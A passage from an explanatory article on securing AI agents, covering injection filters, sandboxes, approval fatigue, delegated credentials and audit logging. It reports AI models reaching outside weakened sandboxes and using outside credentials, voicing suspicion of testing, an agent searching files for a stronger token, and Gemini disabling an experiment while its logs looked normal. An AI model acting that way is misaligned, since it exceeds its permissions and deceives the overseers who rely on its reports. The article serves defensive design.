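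Arithmetic supports Howe when an attacker is persistent. If a filter misses 1% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through. This is why Willison calls 99% "a failing grade" in application security. If the filter misses only 0.1%, the chance falls to about 10%, which gives the defender much more time to notice the attacker and cut them off. So a filter that is certain to fail eventually can still be worth having, but its value depends heavily on its miss rate.

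That rate is now low for the best models. In the July 2026 test, all 720 injection attempts against three Claude models failed. By the usual statistical rule for a run of zeros, the true success rate could still have been as high as about 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker would need around 170 independent attempts for an even chance of success.

Models have also become less likely to misuse access when nobody is attacking them. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. Recent models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier ones. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec,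 2026), in Help Net Security, reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, released in November, used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

That is a fall of about 92%, which is strong evidence that training can make a substantial difference. The scenarios were built to tempt Mythos 5.2, so the result doesn't mean that it misuses credentials in 3.1% of real tasks. Compared with other recent Claude models, it also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

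The same research shows why hard boundaries need support. Once a sandbox has a hole, the model's own behavior may be all that keeps it inside. O'Rahilly and Kaviani report that simple measures at deployment cut how often models reached outside by up to 96%. Their recommendations include describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, an instruction that counts as a soft boundary by Bargury's definition.

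Even so, Anthropic does not rely on its models behaving well. It warns that better-aligned models are not necessarily less risky, because more capable models are also better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Willison (2026), in *How we contain Claude across products*, quotes the company's aim of setting "a hard boundary on what an agent can reach". For example, if a credential never enters the sandbox, neither an attacker nor a capable model can take it out.

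### What guardrails can catch

Guardrails are most useful when an agent's permissions have to allow the harmful act. The clinical-trial agents must read patients' records to match patients to trials, so a read-only account would not stop them from answering an intrusive question about one patient. A topic rule might block the question, and an output check might hold back the answer. The Vader character's only job was to talk, so there were no unneeded permissions to remove.

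Soft boundaries also work where hard ones are difficult to build. Zenity Labs notes that a hard boundary requires knowing the whole environment, and a company seldom does when its agent works across many vendors' systems. Despite his criticism, Bargury gives an example of a soft boundary that worked: GPT-4o refused to store a malicious memory he had planted in a Google Drive document. He also concedes that hard boundaries make agents less useful, and says that vendors under pressure to win users had been removing them. Anthropic, for instance, was at first reluctant to let Claude browse the web but later allowed it.

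Guardrails can make an agent less useful too. In her talk, Howe said that a good runtime product needs high accuracy, low delay and an acceptable cost, and each extra check adds delay and cost. Accuracy includes letting legitimate requests through. A keyword rule broad enough to catch every attempt to change an FVC value might also block a researcher who asks which trials accept patients whose FVC has changed in the past month.

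## How can agents work with fewer approvals and still be accountable?

Approving every action an agent takes can take someone an hour a day, whereas a researcher wrongly blocked by a filter loses a minute. People who face that many requests stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue that Howe considers "a real concern". In her main article, published by AI Cyber (2026), she suggests that teams consider adding an AI approval to the human one.

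Howe lists user approval as a hard boundary, but only the pause for approval is hard. An AI approver is a soft boundary by her own definition. Antigravity's default setting amounted to an AI approver, and it let a hostile command through.

### What a second approver adds

Suppose a coding agent asks its user for approval 200 times a day, and one request in 500 is harmful. That makes 0.4 harmful requests a day. If the user misses 20% of them, they approve one every 12.5 days on average. If each request takes 15 seconds to review, the user also spends 50 minutes a day on approvals.

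The effect of adding a model that misses 10% of harmful requests depends heavily on how its approval is combined with the user's, which Howe doesn't specify. If both must approve every request, and their mistakes are unrelated, a harmful one gets through about every 125 days. The user still has 200 requests to read, though, and may read them less carefully knowing that a model checks them too. Their mistakes could also coincide, because a command disguised as routine maintenance might fool both.

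The alternative is for the model to approve whatever looks safe and send the user only the rest. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests, the user sees four or five requests a day instead of 200. But no one reviews the harmful requests the model misses, and if the user is no more careful than before, a harmful action gets through about every nine days, which is worse than having no model. This arrangement beats the user working alone only if the user misses fewer than about 11% of the harmful requests that reach them. That seems achievable with so few requests to read, but a team would need to measure it.

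Greg Pstrucha, a developer at the software company Sentry, raised a related objection in AI Engineer's *The Great Loops Debate* (2026), a conference panel that Howe moderated. He argued that using a second model to check the first adds uncertainty, and he prefers ordinary software checks wherever possible. Another panellist, Geoffrey Huntley, described a check that needs no human attention. A small program inspects each change before a coding agent can save it to the project's history. If the change breaks a rule, such as a ban on one part of the code depending on another, the program rejects it and explains why, and the agent tries again. Such a check suits rules that a programmer can write down in advance. AI Engineer points out in its notes on the talk that a check running on the developer's own machine provides feedback but is not by itself a tamper-resistant security boundary.

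### Letting the agent work in a sandbox

A sandbox removes the need for many approvals by limiting the damage a bad command can do. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the sandbox lets commands change files in the project folder and contact approved websites. Commands that stay within those limits run without a prompt, and the user must approve anything beyond them. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use.

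In the example above, a cut of that size would leave 32 requests a day, or eight minutes' work. The effect on safety is less certain. The prompts that disappear are mostly for actions the sandbox can contain, so all the harmful requests might be among the 32 that remain. One would still get through every 12.5 days if the user kept missing 20% of the harmful requests, or every 50 days if the lighter load cut the miss rate to 5%. Anthropic's figure measures interruptions, so it doesn't show which miss rate is closer to the truth.

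Limits on file access and network access depend on each other. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out any secret it can read, and one that can change files anywhere might alter the settings that restrict its network access. Even with a list of approved websites, a hijacked agent that is allowed to contact GitHub could post private code to an attacker's repository there.

Credentials are a bigger gap. An agent with a token that can delete a company's cloud database can do so even if its access to local files is restricted, because the deletion happens on the cloud provider's computers. During the debate, Howe asked how anyone could be confident that agents would not overstep their permissions "while ruthlessly pursuing their goals". Ian Livingstone, Keycard's chief executive, answered that he was not confident at all, and that protection has to come from the infrastructure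 around the model. Huntley then described an agent that tries to deploy a web service, finds that its token lacks the necessary rights, and starts searching the computer's files for a more powerful one. He advised against keeping secrets in files.

Howe's article recommends running high-risk actions in sandboxes "with short term credentials". A token that expires after ten minutes is of little use to a thief who finds it in a log the next day, but the agent itself can still use it to delete a database in seconds. Preventing that requires a token with narrower permissions.

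She also lists "ephemeral, context-aware auth" without explaining it. The term generally means granting access for a short time and only when the circumstances justify it. For example, a customer-support agent might be able to read a customer's file only while that customer has an open complaint. This could spare a person from approving each lookup, provided the agent can't open complaints itself.

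### One request with two kinds of credential

Priya, an invented sales manager, asks her agent to move a customer meeting from Tuesday to Thursday. The simplest way to let it do so is to give it her login. The calendar service then treats whatever the agent does as Priya's own action.

Security engineers call this impersonation. Zitadel's *AI Agent Identity* says an audit trail that names the user when an agent acted "is a lie". Zitadel sells identity software, but its distinction between impersonation and delegation comes from RFC 8693, the internet standard for exchanging one access token for another. Under impersonation, a service can't distinguish the agent from the user. Delegation lets the agent keep its own identity and shows the service that the agent is acting for someone else. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used sign-in standards, also favours delegation in its 2025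 paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI*.

Howe has not published a step-by-step account of how delegation should work. Her Keycard colleague Kim Maida gave one in a talk that AI Engineer (2026) wrote up. Applied to Priya's meeting, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Priya logs in and agrees to delegate some of her permissions, in this case reading and changing her calendar. An authorisation server issues a token that identifies her and represents the access she has delegated.
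2. The agent's model proposes a tool call to move the meeting.
3. Before making the call, the program running the agent proves its own identity to a token service and presents Priya's token.
4. The token service checks both identities and the company's policy. It then issues a new token that works only with the calendar service.
5. The program sends the request with the new token, and the calendar service moves the meeting.

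The model never needs access to either token. The following comparison assumes the company has set the final token to last five minutes and to name both Priya and the agent.

| | Priya's login | Delegated token |
|---|---|---|
| What it permits | Anything Priya can do in her calendar, mail and files | Reading and changing her calendar |
| When it expires | When her session ends, perhaps weeks later | After five minutes |
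| How to revoke it | End her session or change her password, which may lock her out too | Withdraw this agent's access, while Priya stays logged in |
| Whom the calendar's records show | Priya | The agent, acting for Priya |

Revoking an agent's access does not always take effect immediately, because many services check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the server that issued it. The agent would be unable to get new tokens but could keep using its current one for up to five minutes.

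The delegated token would also let the agent move the wrong meeting, or all of them. A permission covering one event would prevent that, but only if the calendar service offers such narrow permissions. With delegation, everyone can see whose agent made the mistake, and the mistake can affect only the calendar.

AI Engineer's *Identity and access management for AI agents* describes software that Keycard, Howe's employer, sells for this approach. The software ties each permission to the user, agent, device and task, and narrows permissions further when one agent hands work to another. It holds credentials in memory and lets them expire when the session closes, which could prevent leaks like the one in OWASP's GitHub example. Keycard introduced the product in early access in 2026, and these descriptions don't include measurements of how many attacks or mistakes it stops.

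### When the other side won't accept an agent

Delegation works only if the outside service recognises it. The position paper *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* says the service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the action. The service can't verify any of these from a borrowed password.

Some companies have responded by shutting agents out. Smalley (2026), in *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats*, reported in November that United Airlines would stop agents from managing customers' bookings and buying flights. United warned that sharing a login with an outside assistant could expose private information and lead to unwanted purchases. A week earlier, Bank of America had told customers never to give agents their user IDs and passwords. Delegated tokens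 would remove the need to share passwords, but an agent with permission to buy a ticket could still buy the wrong one.

AI Engineer's list of Howe's talks includes a 2026 session called *An AI Agent Got Its User Banned From Resy*, with Keycard, JPMorgan Chase and AAuth, a project on authorisation for agents. Resy is a restaurant-booking service. The listing doesn't describe what the agent did or what Howe argued, but the title suggests a practical problem with agents using their users' logins. A service that can't tell an agent from its user may be unable to block one without blocking the other.

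### Who did the work, and for whom?

The Great Loops Debate took up the same problem inside software companies. A loop here is a program that keeps restarting a coding agent until it reaches a goal. Huntley created a well-known loop named Ralph, which repeatedly gives the agent the same instructions while the project's files preserve its progress. Nobody can approve each step of a loop that runs overnight, so accountability has to come from something other than step-by-step approval.

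As moderator, Howe mostly asked questions, but she made arguments in some of them. She pointed out that employers hold people responsible for the code they ship, even if an agent wrote it. Git, the standard system for tracking changes to code, allows only one signature on each change. She asked Livingstone whether companies were ready to have agents write and review all their code "if we can't determine who did the work" and on whose behalf.

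Livingstone replied that responsibility must always rest with a person or a company, because only they can suffer consequences. He wants a chain of signatures from the person's original instruction through the agent's work to the finished code. Huntley objected that software engineers don't carry personal liability now, so the profession had never settled the matter even before agents. Neither was speaking for Howe, though she assumed in her question that someone must be able to trace the work.

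Howe argued that agents in a loop can learn faster by reading notes other agents have left, but that the system may not record which agent wrote a note or who may read it. She said this might do for a prototype but "definitely not for production". Giving each agent a private memory solves the access problem but stops agents from learning from each other's notes. Livingstone called the problem unsolved. He suggested treating memories as ordinary text files with access rules attached, which he said was possible with existing parts but unwieldy.

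The exchange is relevant to the memory poisoning that Howe demonstrated with her invoice agent, though she didn't make that connection on stage. In a shared store, one bad approval could become a precedent for every agent that reads it. A record of who wrote each note would let a team find and delete everything that came from the compromised agent. Howe was asking about identity and access, and her interviewee heads the company that employs her and sells products for both, so the choice of topics is weak evidence of which problems matter most.

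### What a log should record

Fortune (2026) describes a dispute that good records can fail to settle. A user tells an agent to find a shirt but not buy it, and a charge appears anyway. Each company involved can verify the part of the transaction it saw, but none of their records connects the charge to the user's instruction. An investigator has to establish whether this agent, acting for this person, stayed within the limits of this task.

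Howe has published very little on logging, and her main article doesn't discuss it. The shirt dispute and the debate over signatures both suggest that the log entry for Priya's meeting should contain at least:

- Priya's identity and her original instruction, including any limit she set;
- the identity and version of the agent, and of any other agent that passed the request along;
- the permission it used and when that expired, with a reference number for the token but not the token itself, which a reader of the log could steal;
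- the name of whoever approved the action and what they saw, or the rule that let it run without approval;
- the tool call, with the old and new meeting times;
- the calendar service's response, including any refusal;
- the time, and a task number that the calendar service also records.

Refused requests are easy to leave out of a log, but they can be its most useful part. Huntley's agent, looking for a stronger token, would have requests rejected before it found one, and a team that logged only successful actions would see what looked like an ordinary deployment.

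The result should come from the calendar service, because an agent's own account of what it did may be wrong. In the simulation that Lynch and colleagues described, Gemini disabled an experiment while the logs showed it running normally. For the same reason, the agent should not be able to edit the log. In another article in the same issue of AI Cyber as Howe's, Brian Fricke, security chief at City National Bank of Florida, asks vendors for logs that someone else can verify.

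A full log would include Priya's instructions, which may contain confidential details about a customer, so the company would also have to restrict who can read the log and decide how long to keep it.

Keycard advertises records tied to the identity of the user and agent, which a security team can use to investigate an action and revoke access. In the United States, records like these could become a legal requirement for some agents under the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026. According to Fortune, the bill would generally require agents with authority to act for a user to keep real-time records of their actions, and would require that authority to be limited and revocable.

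### Deciding what an agent may do alone

Howe's recommendations imply a scheme for deciding which actions an agent may take freely, which need approval and which to forbid, though she has not published one. The clearest part concerns what to forbid. Her clinical-trial agents were never supposed to change patients' records, and she tells builders to remove tools they don't plan to use. This suggests that a team should start by taking away everything the task doesn't require. Nobody then has to approve or refuse those actions, however persuasive the agent's request.

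Howe gives two examples of actions that need approval: sending email from an executive's inbox and running arbitrary commands on a developer's computer. Both can do harm that is hard to undo. That is plausibly what links them, but she doesn't state it as a rule.

Howe's argument suggests that the remaining actions could run without approval if the agent works in a sandbox and holds only narrow, short-lived credentials. She doesn't say whether a good sandbox can replace approval for arbitrary commands. Her worry about approval fatigue suggests it should, at least for commands that can't reach anything outside the sandbox.

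On that reading, a coding agent could edit files in its own copy of a project and run tests without asking. It would need approval to publish a new version to customers, and it would have no access to the customer database or its own log. The team would also have to decide what the agent can do after it is refused an action. If it could always ask the user for broader access, the forbidden actions would become approval requests, and a tired user might grant them.

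Some approvals can't go to an AI. United notes that passengers checking in must confirm that their bags contain no banned substances, such as explosives, and that the rules require a human to do this. An agent hasn't seen what is in the bags, though it could fill in the rest of the form.
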